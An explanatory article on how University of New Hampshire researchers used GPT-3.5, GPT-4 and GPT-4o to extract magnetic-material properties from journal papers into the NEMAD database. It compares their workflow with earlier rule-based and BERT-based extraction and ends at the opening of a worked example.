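# How language models built the NEMAD database of magnetic materials

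## What is NEMAD, and what does one entry record?

The Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD) is an online collection of magnetic materials and their measured properties, especially the temperatures at which they lose their magnetic order. Three researchers at the University of New Hampshire built it: Suman Itani, a doctoral student in physics; Yibo Zhang, a postdoctoral researcher in physics and chemistry; and Jiadong Zang, the physics professor who conceived the project. They used large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to extract measurements from published papers into a table. Each row of the table is one entry, and the September 2025 version has 67,573 entries.

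The practical motive for NEMAD is to find strong permanent magnets that don't need rare-earth elements. The magnets in electric vehicles and power generators rely on these elements, which are expensive, imported and increasingly hard to get, according to the university's announcement of the database, *UNH Researchers Harness AI to Discover Magnetic Materials* (Potier, 2025). A substitute may exist among untried combinations of elements, but there are potentially millions of those and each laboratory test takes time and money, so researchers want to predict which ones are worth testing.

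A machine-learning model can make such predictions if it has enough measured examples to learn from. Physicists have published magnetic transition temperatures for more than a century, but the values are scattered through the text and tables of tens of thousands of articles. Itani, Zhang and Zang (2024), in *Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD)*, add that earlier models had very few examples of materials that stay magnetic at high temperature, so their predictions may be poorest for the materials that engineers most want.

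### Why not calculate the properties instead?

Physicists can compute many properties of a solid from quantum mechanics, without measurements. The standard method is density functional theory (DFT). It is impractical to track how every electron in a crystal pushes on every other, so DFT uses only the density of electrons at each point and looks for the density with the lowest energy. This would give exact results if physicists knew the exact formula for the energy, but they have to approximate one part of it, the exchange-correlation term, which covers the subtler ways electrons influence each other.

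The approximations work well for most non-magnetic materials. But in many magnets the electrons are strongly correlated, meaning that each electron's behavior depends heavily on the others, and the common approximations often give the wrong magnetic state. *GPTArticleExtractor* (Zhang, Itani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the manganese oxide Mn₃O₄, whose magnetic interactions can be calculated correctly only with a much more computationally demanding class of approximation. It also cites a comparison in which no approximation worked under all conditions.

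Transition temperatures are even harder to calculate. An ordinary DFT calculation describes a material at absolute zero, so it doesn't give a Curie temperature directly. A physicist has to take the strength of the interactions between atoms from the calculation, put them into a simplified model of the magnet, and find the temperature at which the model loses its magnetic order. According to Itani and colleagues, this gives good results only for a short list of materials. It also requires a known crystal structure, and it needs much more computation when the repeating unit of the crystal is large.

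The big databases of calculated properties do not solve the problem. The best known is the Materials Project, and *A New Workflow for Materials Discovery* (Schoener, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the project's own maintainers caution users against taking its calculated magnetic orderings as predictions of the true ones.

### Ferromagnets, antiferromagnets and their temperatures

Many atoms behave like tiny bar magnets, and physicists call the strength of each one its magnetic moment. In a ferromagnet such as iron, the moments line up and add together, which is why a piece of iron can become a magnet. Heat disrupts this alignment, and above the Curie temperature a ferromagnet loses its spontaneous magnetization. Kiel University's *Ferromagnetic Materials*, a teaching page with values from Charles Kittel's solid-state physics textbook, lists Curie temperatures of 1,043 kelvin (K),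 or 770 °C, for iron, 627 K for nickel, and 292 K, or about 19 °C, for gadolinium. Gadolinium therefore stops being a ferromagnet in a warm room.

In an antiferromagnet, neighboring magnetic moments point in opposite directions and cancel, so the material has magnetic order but no overall magnetic pull. Chromium is one example. An antiferromagnet loses its order above its Néel temperature, which the reference site KnowledgeDoor lists as 311 K for a strain-free single crystal of chromium.

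Some materials have both temperatures. Dysprosium, a rare-earth metal, becomes antiferromagnetic on cooling through about 180 K and then ferromagnetic at 88 K.

The Curie-Weiss temperature takes more explaining, because nothing visible happens at it. Above its ordering temperature a magnetic material still responds weakly to a magnetic field. Physicists call the size of that response, relative to the field, the susceptibility χ. They measure it at a series of temperatures *T* and fit the results to the formula

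χ = *C* / (*T* − Θ)

where *C* is a constant for the material and Θ is the Curie-Weiss temperature. A positive Θ means that the moments mostly favor lining up, and a negative one that they mostly favor opposing each other. The larger the number, the stronger the preference.

Θ is useful when compared with the Néel temperature, *T*<sub>N</sub>. For manganese oxide, MnO, textbooks give a Θ of about −610 K and a *T*<sub>N</sub> of only 116 K. The moments interact strongly, but they settle into an orderly pattern only when the crystal is very cold, because some of the interactions work against others. Physicists call this conflict frustration. Burganova, Piyanzina and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect prediction and screening of frustrated magnetic materials using machine learning*, measure it with the ratio |Θ|/*T*<sub>N</sub>, which is a little over 5 for MnO. They took their training data from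 NEMAD, which has a column for each of the two temperatures.

### Properties of the magnet and of the crystal

Magnetization is the total magnetic moment per unit of volume. Remanence is the magnetization that a material, such as the neodymium-iron-boron in strong headphone magnets, keeps after a powerful magnetic field is applied and then switched off. Coercivity is the strength of the opposing field needed to bring that magnetization to zero.

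A permanent magnet needs a high coercivity, but a transformer core needs a very low one because its magnetization has to flip many times a second with little energy loss. Mahata and Priefer (2026) found coercivities from 0.01 to 90,000 oersted in the part of NEMAD they used for *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys*.

Magnetic properties are reported in different units, which makes them awkward to compare. Suzuki's *A material dictionary database to extract information on permanent magnets* lists a remanence of 1.5 tesla for sintered neodymium-iron-boron magnets, while NEMAD records remanence in amperes per meter. The two measures differ only by a constant factor, and 1.5 tesla is roughly 1.19 million amperes per meter. NEMAD records coercivity in a third unit, the oersted, so a multilayer film that Suzuki lists with a coercivity of 1.38 tesla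 would go into NEMAD as 13,800 oersted.

The remaining terms describe how the atoms are arranged. A crystal repeats one small box of atoms, the unit cell, in every direction. The lattice parameters are the lengths of the box's edges and the angles between them. The space group, one of 230, is the full set of symmetries, which are the rotations, reflections and shifts that leave the arrangement looking the same. Iron at room temperature has a cubic cell with an atom at each corner and one in the middle, an edge of 0.287 nanometers, and the space group that crystallographers write as *Im*3̄*m*. Above 912 °C, the atoms rearrange so that the cube has one at the center of each face instead of one in the middle. Many stainless steels keep this second arrangement at room temperature, and a fridge magnet doesn't stick to them. The chemical formula alone does not determine whether a material is a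 magnet, so the database also records the structure.

### The fifteen fields

Itani and colleagues list fifteen fields for each entry in the September 2024 version (the 2024 release). The table below gives the fields and their units. As an example, the last column is filled in as far as possible from a single source, Kiel University's page, for chromium dioxide, the magnetic coating of old "chrome" cassette tapes. The example is not copied from NEMAD, where an entry would take its values from a journal article and record that article's identifier.

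| Field | Unit | What goes in it | Chromium dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical composition | – | Formula of the material | CrO₂ |
| Curie | K | Curie temperature | 386 |
| Néel | K | Néel temperature | – |
| Curie-Weiss | K | Curie-Weiss temperature | – |
| Crystal structure | – | Text | – |
| Lattice structure | – | Text | – |
| Lattice parameter | – | Text: size and angles of the unit cell | – |
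| Space group | – | Text: symbol or number | – |
| Coercivity | Oe (oersted) | Reverse field that cancels the magnetization | – |
| Magnetization | A/m | Moment per unit volume | – |
| Magnetic moment | μ<sub>B</sub> (Bohr magnetons) | Strength of the atomic magnets | 2.03 |
| Remanence | A/m | Magnetization left without a field | – |
| Susceptibility | – | Response to a field | – |
| DOI | – | Permanent identifier of the source article | – |
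| Experimental | yes/no | Whether the article reports an experiment | yes |

A paper with X-ray measurements of the same compound would also report that the crystal is tetragonal (a box with a square base), that its atoms are arranged as in the mineral rutile, and that its space group is *P*4₂/*mnm*. It is less clear which of these terms belongs under "crystal structure" and which under "lattice structure", because the team's table of fields describes the two only as the crystal structure and the lattice structure of the compound.

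Entries often have empty cells, because a paper that reports a Curie temperature may not report coercivity, and vice versa. Mahata and Priefer found 1,736 entries with both in the public data. Structural information is also incomplete. For a model that used crystal system and space group as well as composition, Itani and colleagues could assemble 5,176 ferromagnetic entries from a database of 26,706.

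NEMAD lacks two kinds of information that matter more than the gaps, because extracting more data into the existing fields would not supply them. The first is the position of each atom inside the unit cell. Itani and colleagues present their structural fields as the kind of data needed for graph neural networks, which are models that treat a crystal as a network of neighboring atoms. Schoener and colleagues wanted to train such models and found that they could not do it from NEMAD alone. A space group and a cell size narrow down where the atoms can be, but training requires the coordinates, which they had to get from a separate database of crystal structures.

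The fifteen fields also leave out how the material was made, how large its grains were, and the temperature of the measurement. These omissions often matter little for a Curie temperature, but they matter more for coercivity, because heat treatment and grain structure can change it greatly in an alloy whose formula stays the same. A coercivity in NEMAD is best read as the value for one particular sample, and identifying that sample requires following the DOI to the paper.

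### From 2,035 entries to 67,573

NEMAD grew out of a database of 2,035 entries that Zhang and colleagues published in January 2024 with their first extraction workflow, GPTArticleExtractor. They built it by processing 22,120 articles from a single journal, the *Journal of Magnetism and Magnetic Materials*. In September 2024 the team described NEMAD under its present name, with 26,706 entries from a wider set of journals. A revised description from September 2025 lists 67,573 entries in the 2025 release.

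The journal *Nature Communications* published the work on 24 October 2025, and the university announced it on 3 November. Two days later, the Concord Monitor (2025), a New Hampshire newspaper, reprinted the news on its science blog. The website SciTechDaily ran a version of the university's text, *Breakthrough AI Tool Identifies 25 Previously Unknown Magnetic Materials* (Potier, 2026), on 8 February 2026. By the end of that month, the trade site Electronics For You had published its own short report, *Reducing Reliance On Rare Earth Magnets* (Aafreen).

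Later users sometimes describe the database differently. In October 2026, Burganova and colleagues reported starting from "more than 33 000 records" with 19 features each. Neither number matches the 2024 release, and the record count is about half that of the 2025 release. They may have used only part of the database.

The inclusion rule may also have changed. For the 2024 release, Itani and colleagues kept a composition only if it came with a transition temperature. Mahata and Priefer describe a looser rule, under which any one magnetic property was enough. If their description fits the 2025 release, some of the growth comes from entries that the 2024 rule would have excluded, though how much is not documented.

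### Why 67,573 entries are not 67,573 materials

Each entry records one composition and the properties that one source reports for it. Two papers about the same compound therefore produce two entries, and a paper about five compositions produces five.

Repeated entries for the same formula are worth keeping because a material's magnetic properties can depend on the form of the sample. KnowledgeDoor lists measured Néel temperatures for pure chromium of 311 K in a strain-free single crystal and 120 ± 10 K in a sample made of nanometer-sized grains. A database limited to one row per formula would have to drop one of these values or report an average that matches neither measurement.

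NEMAD shows the same thing on a larger scale. In their subset, Mahata and Priefer found 164 compositions with more than one record. Typically, the Curie temperatures for a single composition spanned 42 K, and the highest coercivity was about four times the lowest. They attribute this to differences in processing, sample form and measurement, and to possible parsing or transcription mistakes. Readers can't tell from the rows alone which of these is responsible.

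The 2024 release of NEMAD covers roughly 17,000 different materials. To train their models, Itani and colleagues reduced its 26,706 entries to 11,923 distinct ferromagnetic compositions and 5,389 distinct antiferromagnetic ones, or 17,312 in all. For another model, they combined the database with 11,389 non-magnetic materials and got 28,168 unique items, which leaves 16,779 magnetic ones. The second count is about 500 lower, probably because some compositions are on both lists, though some entries may also have been discarded because a program could not use their formulas or values.

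No such breakdown is documented for the 2025 release. Its 67,573 entries certainly cover fewer distinct materials than that, but scaling up the 2024 figures would be an unreliable way to estimate how many, because a database drawn from more papers may well repeat popular compounds more often.

Most of the press coverage confused entries with materials. Potier's announcement on the university's website correctly refers to "67,573 magnetic materials entries", and Aafreen also wrote of entries. The Concord Monitor's reprint and the SciTechDaily version instead give 67,573 magnetic materials. Both also count 25 newly identified compounds as part of the database, although these are predictions by models trained on it. The reporters are not really to blame for calling the entries materials, because Itani and colleagues themselves wrote of "26,706 magnetic materials" in 2024, and the phrase has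 spread from there into research papers. *Explainable AI for Curie Temperature Prediction in Magnetic Materials* (2025) repeats it and then describes removing the duplicates.

### What the 2024 release contains

About 65% of the entries in the 2024 release are ferromagnets and about 33% are antiferromagnets. Around 3% have both a Curie and a Néel temperature, like dysprosium. (The figures are rounded, hence the extra percent.)

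These labels depend on which temperature the source reported, and nobody examined the magnetic structure of each material. An entry with only a Néel temperature counts as an antiferromagnet, and one with a Curie temperature counts as a ferromagnet. Ferrimagnets also have Curie temperatures, so the ferromagnet group must include many of them, and Mahata and Priefer did find ferrimagnets in the NEMAD data they used. In a ferrimagnet, such as the lodestone mineral magnetite, opposing moments are unequal and cancel only in part. The distinction matters a good deal to someone studying why the moments line up, though hardly at all to someone looking for a material that sticks to a fridge.

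The entries cover 84 elements. Common ones include iron, cobalt, nickel, manganese, lanthanum, strontium, copper, boron, aluminum, chromium and cerium. Roughly 40% of the materials combine three elements, and most of the others have two, four or five. Many of the materials contain no rare earths, which is encouraging for the team's search. The Curie temperatures are less encouraging, since about 51% of the distinct ferromagnetic compositions have one below 300 K, so they are not ferromagnetic at room temperature, and only 22% stay ferromagnetic above 600 K.

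Itani and colleagues offer two explanations for the database's two-to-one ratio of ferromagnets to antiferromagnets, which should not be read as a fact about nature. First, metals can be mixed in endless proportions, every mixture counts as a new composition, and iron-rich mixtures tend to be ferromagnetic. Second, the articles behind the 2024 release came from Elsevier journals, whereas physicists who study transition-metal oxides, many of which are antiferromagnetic, often publish elsewhere, for example with the American Physical Society.

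Later work fits the first explanation. Schoener and colleagues matched NEMAD entries by formula to known structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. More of the matched entries had Néel temperatures (11,292) than Curie temperatures (8,213), the reverse of the pattern in NEMAD as a whole. Alloys with arbitrary proportions would be the hardest to match, so a surplus of alloys among the ferromagnets would produce this result. The evidence is only suggestive, because one NEMAD entry can match several structures and Schoener and colleagues may have started from a later release with a different mix of entries.

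## How were magnetic data extracted before, and how did the team's first workflow do it?

Extracting a Curie temperature from a paper sounds like a simple search: find a formula, find a number followed by K, and write the two down together. That works if the sentence has one of each. Here is an invented sentence with two:

> Compared with NiFe₂O₄, CoFe₂O₄ has a lower Curie temperature, 793 K instead of 858 K.

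A human reader can tell that 793 K belongs to the cobalt compound because the sentence says that compound has the lower temperature. A program that pairs formulas and numbers in order of appearance would get both materials wrong, and one that gives each formula the nearest number would assign 793 K to both.

Two formulas and two temperatures make four possible pairs, and only two are right. Physicists often study a series of related compositions in one paper, and ten compositions and ten temperatures make 100 possible pairs, of which ten are right. Sometimes the formula for a composition isn't written out. A paper may give a general formula once, with a variable *x* for the proportion of an element, and later report only that the Néel temperature is 200 K for *x* = 0.9.

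### Grammar rules and learned sentence patterns

*Auto-generated materials database of Curie and Néel temperatures via semi-supervised relationship extraction* (Court and Cole, 2018) extracted magnetic data with a toolkit called ChemDataExtractor, which recognizes chemical names and then applies hand-written grammar rules to sentences and tables. A rule might match a compound, the words "has a Curie temperature of", a number and a unit, in that order.

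These rules had a precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) above 90% on organic chemistry, but only 66% on papers about magnetic materials. Some authors gave the value of *x* separately from the formula, and others introduced a compound once and then called it "(1)". Court and Cole wrote extra rules for such cases, but a rule still fails if the wording differs slightly from what its programmer expected.

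They therefore added a fallback, a modified version of an algorithm called Snowball, which learns sentence patterns from examples. The original Snowball extracted facts with two parts, an organization and its location, but a magnetic measurement has four: the compound, the name of the temperature, the number and the unit. Court and Cole went through 400 articles by hand and noted 870 such facts, for instance that BiFeO₃ has a Néel temperature of 640 K. The program found the sentences that contained these facts, grouped those with similar wording and the same order of parts, and derived a pattern from each group. One pattern covers sentences that give the temperatures of two compounds using the words "have" and "respectively".

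Each pattern has a confidence *C*, which is the share of its matches in the training sentences that were correct. When a new sentence resembles one or more patterns, the program calculates its confidence in the extracted fact as

confidence = 1 − (1 − *C*₁*s*₁)(1 − *C*₂*s*₂)…

where *s* is the similarity between the sentence and each pattern, from 0 to 1. Suppose that a sentence has a similarity of 0.85 to a pattern with a confidence of 0.9. The result is 0.765, below the cutoff of 0.8, so the program rejects the fact. If the sentence matches a second pattern equally well, the confidence rises to about 0.94 and the program accepts it. The invented sentence about the two ferrites would probably match nothing, unless the training articles had a similar "compared with … instead of" construction. It would then be lost, which Court and Cole preferred to a wrong record.

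Court and Cole ran the system on 68,078 articles from three publishers and got 39,822 records, 28,482 with Curie temperatures and 11,340 with Néel temperatures. (Zhang and colleagues later mistakenly described the 39,822 records as articles.) The hand-written rules produced nearly all of the records, and only 1,350 came through Snowball. Precision, the share of records that were fully correct, was 73% in a random sample of 200 records and 82% in a separate sample of 200 Snowball records. Court and Cole warned that the overall precision might be closer to 66%, the figure for the rules alone. Recall, the share of the facts in the papers that the system found, was 56% in a test on 50 articles.

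The system also recorded some temperatures as magnetic Curie temperatures when they were not. The usual abbreviation, *T*<sub>c</sub>, can also stand for the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, and Court and Cole acknowledge that many of their Curie records are wrong for this reason. A related problem affects the example they highlight, bismuth ferrite (BiFeO₃), which is the most common inorganic compound in the database, with 920 records. They calculated an average Néel temperature of 644 K and an average Curie temperature of 1,097 K. Both agree with accepted values, but the second is the temperature at which bismuth ferrite loses its electric polarization, which physicists also call a Curie temperature. A model trained on these records would wrongly learn that bismuth ferrite, an antiferromagnet, is a ferromagnet with a high Curie temperature.

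Later versions of the toolkit did better on other properties. *A Database of Stress-Strain Properties Auto-generated from the Scientific Literature using ChemDataExtractor* reports 720,308 records with a precision of 82% and a recall of 92%. But the 2018 magnetic database contained only compositions and transition temperatures, with no crystal structures or coercivities.

### Learning from labeled sentences

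In *A rule-free workflow for the automated generation of databases from scientific literature*, Gilligan, Cobelli and colleagues (2023) replaced the grammar rules with BERT, a 2018 language model that interprets each word using the words on both sides of it. They fine-tuned BERT (trained it further on a small set of labeled examples) separately for three tasks.

The first BERT model picked out sentences likely to report a Curie temperature, and reduced about 180,000 articles to 55,000 sentences. The second marked the compounds and temperatures in each sentence. If it found one of each, the program assumed that they belonged together. If it found more, the program made a copy of the sentence for every possible pair, with that pair marked, and a third model judged whether the marked compound had the marked temperature. The ferrite sentence would produce four copies:

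| Marked compound | Marked temperature | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| NiFe₂O₄ | 793 K | no |
| NiFe₂O₄ | 858 K | yes |
| CoFe₂O₄ | 793 K | yes |
| CoFe₂O₄ | 858 K | no |

The team trained this third model on only 200 labeled sentences and could prepare the whole workflow in about a week, most of it spent on labeling. But matching compounds to temperatures was the hardest of the three tasks. On 50 test sentences, the third model had a precision of 72% and a recall of 64%.

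The finished database has 3,518 entries, each a ferromagnetic compound with its Curie temperature. Itani and colleagues report 3,613, which may come from a different version of the paper.

Gilligan and colleagues could compare their results with a large hand-collected set of Curie temperatures, which Court and Cole lacked. They found 262 compounds that were in the hand-collected set and in both automatic databases. For these compounds, the team's values were off by 50 K on average, and ChemDataExtractor's by 48 K. These averages are a little misleading, because most values were right and the rest could be wrong by any amount, as one would expect if the program had picked up the wrong number.

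When the program skipped the third model and accepted every possible pair of compound and temperature in each sentence, the average error rose only from 50 K to 52 K. One likely reason is that many entries came from sentences with a single compound and a single temperature, so only one pair was possible. Another is that the comparison used the median of all the values found for a compound, which can hide a few bad pairs. Still, the test gives little evidence that the model had solved the problem of matching compounds to temperatures.

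The programs made other errors because they processed one sentence at a time. For example, "This critical temperature for Fe is 1,538 °C" looks like a Curie temperature unless one knows that the previous sentence was about melting. Both automatic databases also have a suspicious cluster of Curie temperatures around 300 K that the hand-collected data lack. Gilligan and colleagues suggest that the programs sometimes mistook the room temperature at which a measurement was made for the Curie temperature, though recent research may also favor materials that lose their magnetism near room temperature.

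The BERT workflow did not extract structural information or read tables, where authors often put the results for a series of compositions. Zhang and colleagues object that neither it nor the 2018 system separated experimental papers from theoretical ones, so calculated temperatures could be mixed with measured ones.

The two automatic databases drew on similar literature but had only 694 compounds in common, so each must have missed a lot that the other found. Combining them reduced the average error on the 262 shared compounds to 38 K, so there was more to gain from extracting more data.

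### MAGNDATA, a collection curated by hand

Specialists can avoid many of these mistakes by reading the papers themselves. The Bilbao Crystallographic Server's *MAGNDATA* is a free collection of more than 2,000 published magnetic structures. Its entries are far more detailed than NEMAD's, giving the position of every atom in the crystal and the size and direction of its magnetic moment. Physicists usually work out these structures by firing neutrons at a sample and measuring how they scatter.

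Collecting this detail takes a lot of work. Gallego, Perez-Mato and colleagues (2016), in *MAGNDATA*, launched the collection with just over 400 of the roughly 5,000 structures they estimated had been published. They often had to reinterpret a paper before entering its results, because its description of the structure was ambiguous or left out the symmetry.

A curator can catch mistakes in a paper that an accurate extraction program would copy. *The MAGNDATA database and how to properly report a magnetic structure* (Perez-Mato, 2025) gives a good example. A 2022 paper on the compound SrLaCuSbO₆ presented two magnetic arrangements as rival models that fit the data equally well. The fits were equal because the two models are the same structure in different orientations.

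MAGNDATA had grown to about 2,350 structures by October 2025, and Perez-Mato says that it can stay up to date in the long run only if researchers submit their own results. Itani and colleagues considered it too small for training models, with too few features, and designed for looking up one entry at a time. The last complaint seems a bit harsh today, since the Bilbao Crystallographic Server lets users filter the collection by transition temperature and has instructions for downloading it. The real obstacle is its size, because a model that predicts Curie temperatures needs many thousands of examples but doesn't need the direction of every magnetic moment.

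### GPTArticleExtractor, step by step

Zhang and colleagues wanted to automatically collect transition temperatures and basic structural information. Their workflow, GPTArticleExtractor, used two general-purpose language models from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team gave the models prompts, which are instructions in ordinary English, instead of writing grammar rules or training the models on labeled sentences. Extracting another property would therefore mainly require another question.

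The team downloaded 22,120 articles through Elsevier's text-mining interface, which lets a program request an article by its DOI. All were published in one magnetism journal from 2000 to 2023. They came as XML, a text format that labels parts such as the title, the abstract and each section. Older articles are often available only as PDF files, and the team left those out.

To screen the articles, GPT-3.5 read each title and abstract and answered True or False to whether the article was "a research study about materials". The prompt doesn't mention magnetism, presumably because the choice of journal had already limited the articles to that subject.

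Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The original GPT-3.5 could handle only about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words) at a time, less than a typical full article, so the program cut each article that passed the screening into chunks of 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words.

For each question, the program selected the five chunks most similar to it and gave GPT-3.5 only those. This technique is called retrieval.

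GPT-3.5 answered four separate questions about each article. They asked for the Curie, Néel and other transition temperatures, with the name of each; the chemical compounds studied; a summary of the passages on crystal structure; and a summary of the passages on space groups.

GPT-4 merged GPT-3.5's answers, working from those answers and the paper's title and abstract. The team prompted it to treat the title and abstract as primary sources and the answers as secondary. This was sensible because the title and abstract were the authors' own words, while GPT-3.5 might have misread a passage or made something up. But abstracts often contain rounded numbers or cover only the best sample.

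GPT-4 returned its result as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values that a program can read. For the cobalt compound in the invented sentence, it might look like this:

```
{
  "material": "CoFe2O4",
  "curie_temperature": "793 K",
  "crystal_structure": "spinel",
  "space_group": "Fd-3m"
}
```

A program can put each value in the right column of a table without interpreting any more English. The team then compared the results with the original articles by hand and kept 2,035 entries for their first database.

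### How a program finds similar passages

To compare a question with a chunk of text, the program first uses a separate language model to turn each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This model is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so a passage about "the ferromagnetic transition" can have a vector similar to that of a question about the Curie temperature, even if the two texts share few words.

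Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually no single one has an obvious meaning. An invented example with two numbers is enough to show the method. Suppose that the first number is high for text about magnetic transitions and the second is high for text about crystal structure. The temperature question has the vector (0.9, 0.2), and a chunk describing magnetic measurements has (0.8, 0.3). The program can calculate the straight-line distance between them with Pythagoras's theorem:

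√[(0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.2 − 0.3)²] = √0.02 ≈ 0.14

A smaller distance means the texts are more similar. The table adds two more chunks and a question about structure, whose vector is (0.2, 0.9).

| Chunk | Vector | Distance from temperature question | Distance from structure question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic measurements | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| X-ray results | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Acknowledgments | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

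GPTArticleExtractor kept five chunks per question. If it had kept only one, it would have selected the magnetic measurements for the first question and the X-ray results for the second. It found the chunks with FAISS, a library from Facebook's AI researchers that can search a billion vectors. An article of 8,000 tokens has only 16 chunks, so a much simpler program would have been enough.

The chunks most similar to a question don't always contain the answer. An introduction that lists the Curie temperatures of materials from other studies is also very similar to a question about Curie temperatures, so it may take one of the five places. Zhang and colleagues note that a chunk could end in the middle of a long sentence, leaving GPT-3.5 with the material but not its temperature. They also found that the workflow missed temperatures that appeared only in tables or images.

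### What did it cost to process an article?

Zhang and colleagues give prices of $0.002 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and $0.06 for GPT-4, which was 30 times as expensive. They don't report a total cost, but a rough estimate is possible with a few assumptions:

- The title, abstract, screening prompt and answer come to 400 tokens.
- Each of the four questions uses five full chunks, or 2,500 tokens, plus 250 tokens for the prompt and answer.
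- The final step uses 1,500 tokens, including GPT-4's output.

| Step | Model | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | GPT-3.5 | 400 | $0.0008 |
| Four questions | GPT-3.5 | 11,000 | $0.022 |
| Merging | GPT-4 | 1,500 | $0.09 |
| **Total** | | **12,900** | **about $0.11** |

On these assumptions, GPT-3.5 handled 88% of the tokens for about 20% of the cost. Using GPT-4 for everything would have cost about $0.77 for the same article, or seven times as much. The estimate leaves out the small cost of making the vectors. It is probably too high for GPT-4, because OpenAI charged less for input text than for output text.

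The cost of processing the whole journal depends on how many of its 22,120 articles passed the screening. If only the 4,639 that the workflow identified as reporting magnetic materials went through all the steps, the total was about $540, including the screening of the other articles. If all 22,120 did, it was about $2,500. Using GPT-4 throughout would have raised these totals to roughly $4,000 and $17,000, which is a lot for a university group testing an idea.

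Retrieval broke the reading into pieces small enough for the cheap model, but it may not have reduced the total amount. Four questions with 2,500 tokens of text each add up to 10,000 tokens, more than the 8,000 in the example article, because the same chunk can be used for several questions.

### Did this solve the matching problem?

A language model has a good chance of interpreting the invented ferrite sentence correctly, since it can use the word "lower" as a human reader does. But GPTArticleExtractor used separate prompts for materials and temperatures. GPT-3.5 could correctly return "NiFe₂O₄ and CoFe₂O₄" for one and "Curie temperatures of 793 K and 858 K" for the other. Neither prompt told it to match each temperature to a compound. If its answers didn't include the pairing and the abstract didn't either, GPT-4 would have to guess.

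In the final prompt, Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to identify "the material being studied", in the singular. They use the numbers of articles and entries almost interchangeably when describing their results, which suggests that an article usually produced one entry, even if it covered several compositions. Itani and colleagues later found that when an article reported several materials and properties, the selected chunks sometimes left out important ones. For NEMAD, they therefore switched to a newer model and gave it nearly the whole paper.

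## How does the NEMAD pipeline turn a paper into entries?

For the 2024 release, the team collected the identifiers of about 40,000 articles, downloaded the articles and converted them to plain text. A language model then listed the magnetic materials in each article and their properties.

### Collecting the articles

Itani and colleagues used a web-scraping program, which copies information from web pages, to search journal websites for the keywords "Ferromagnetic", "Anti-ferromagnetic", "Curie" and "Néel" and save the DOIs of the articles it found. On a poster about the same release, they reported more than 50,000 DOIs but the same number of entries, 26,706. They don't explain the difference, but the larger figure may include articles that they couldn't download or use.

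The first database drew on a single magnetism journal. A keyword search across many journals also finds magnets in chemistry and metallurgy papers, but it returns more irrelevant results. "Curie" is the riskiest of the four keywords. It brings in papers on ferroelectrics, whose Curie temperatures have nothing to do with magnetism. Mistaking one of these for a magnetic Curie temperature gave bismuth ferrite a false value in the 2018 database. The keyword may bring in papers on radioactivity too, which scientists used to measure in curies. The search can also miss relevant papers, such as an engineering article on energy losses in transformer steel that uses none of the four words.

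The team then requested each article through the publisher's interface, as it had for the first database. Most arrived as XML.

### From XML to plain text

The tags that label the parts of an XML file sit inside one another. In simplified form, one row of a table might look like this:

```
<row>
  <entry>0.3</entry>
  <entry>365</entry>
</row>
```

The column headings are elsewhere in the file. If they are separated from the rows, nobody can tell that 0.3 is a proportion of strontium and 365 is a temperature in kelvin.

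The team wrote its own parser, a program that removes the tags and keeps the content. The poster describes separate parsers for text and tables. The team saved the results in a CSV file (a plain-text table with commas between the values), with columns for each article's DOI, title, abstract and body.

Converting the tables improved on the BERT workflow and GPTArticleExtractor, which both missed data in tables. The pipeline still can't extract data from graphs, because the plain text includes only their captions. For example, it misses Curie temperatures that a paper plots against composition but doesn't also give as numbers in the text or a table.

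### Writing the prompts

Thirteen of NEMAD's fifteen fields describe the material. Itani and colleagues read papers from a range of publications to learn how authors usually write about each field, then wrote a question for each.

The NEMAD paper's example question asks for the exact composition of the magnetic materials studied in the article, notes that some formulas contain variable proportions, and tells the model to "include any value of the variable mentioned". The word "exact" should discourage answers such as "a manganite" or a laboratory nickname. "Studied in the article" should exclude materials mentioned only for comparison.

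The team also put an example of the desired output into the prompt, a technique called one-shot prompting. Without an example, a model might return "Tc = 365 K" for one article and "orders ferromagnetically at about 365 kelvin" for the next. Both are correct, but a program filling in a table would need extra rules to handle them. One example is usually enough to set the field names and the format of the values.

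The remaining two fields are the DOI, which the program already has, and the yes/no field for experiments. The yes/no field helps users separate measured temperatures from calculated ones, which earlier databases mixed together.

### Why the team stopped using retrieval

At first, Itani and colleagues used retrieval for NEMAD too, but they found that it missed materials when an article covered several and handled formulas containing a variable poorly.

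Both problems come from splitting the paper into chunks. A chunk from the results section may give the Curie temperature of "the *x* = 0.3 sample" without naming any of its elements. The chunk that defines the formula may not rank in the top five, because a sentence about mixing powders in a furnace isn't very similar to a question about Curie temperatures.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, removed the main reason for using retrieval. It can handle 128,000 tokens at a time, about 32 times as many as the original GPT-3.5, so an article of 8,000 tokens takes up about 6% of the space. It was also much cheaper than GPT-4, at a launch price of $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If an article and its prompt total 8,500 tokens and the answer is 1,000, the cost is about 6 cents. That is roughly half of the estimate for GPTArticleExtractor, and the better model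 processes everything. For 40,000 articles, the total would be about $2,300.

The team therefore gave GPT-4o the whole article except for the introduction and the references. They don't explain these exceptions, but leaving out the introduction makes sense because it is full of results from other papers, which a model could easily attribute to the paper at hand. The entry would then have the wrong DOI, and the same measurement could enter the database once for each paper that cites it. Some risk remains, since authors also compare their results with earlier ones in the discussion.

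Itani and colleagues report that the new method gave more complete, precise and organized results, but they don't give figures comparing it with the old one. The number of entries per article is weak evidence in its favor. GPTArticleExtractor produced about one entry for every eleven articles, and the 2024 release has about two for every three. But the two sets of articles were different, and so were the rules for keeping an entry, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the new method.

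It is also unclear whether every entry in the 2024 release came from the new method. The paper's overview diagram still shows articles being split into chunks and a similarity search, although the text describes the whole-article method as the replacement for these steps. The diagram may be out of date, or some entries may be left over from the earlier runs.

### A worked example

Here is an invented paper, with realistic values, on a well-known family of manganese oxides in which strontium gradually replaces lanthanum. Its title gives the general formula, La₁₋ₓSrₓMnO₃. The other relevant information is spread over several sections:

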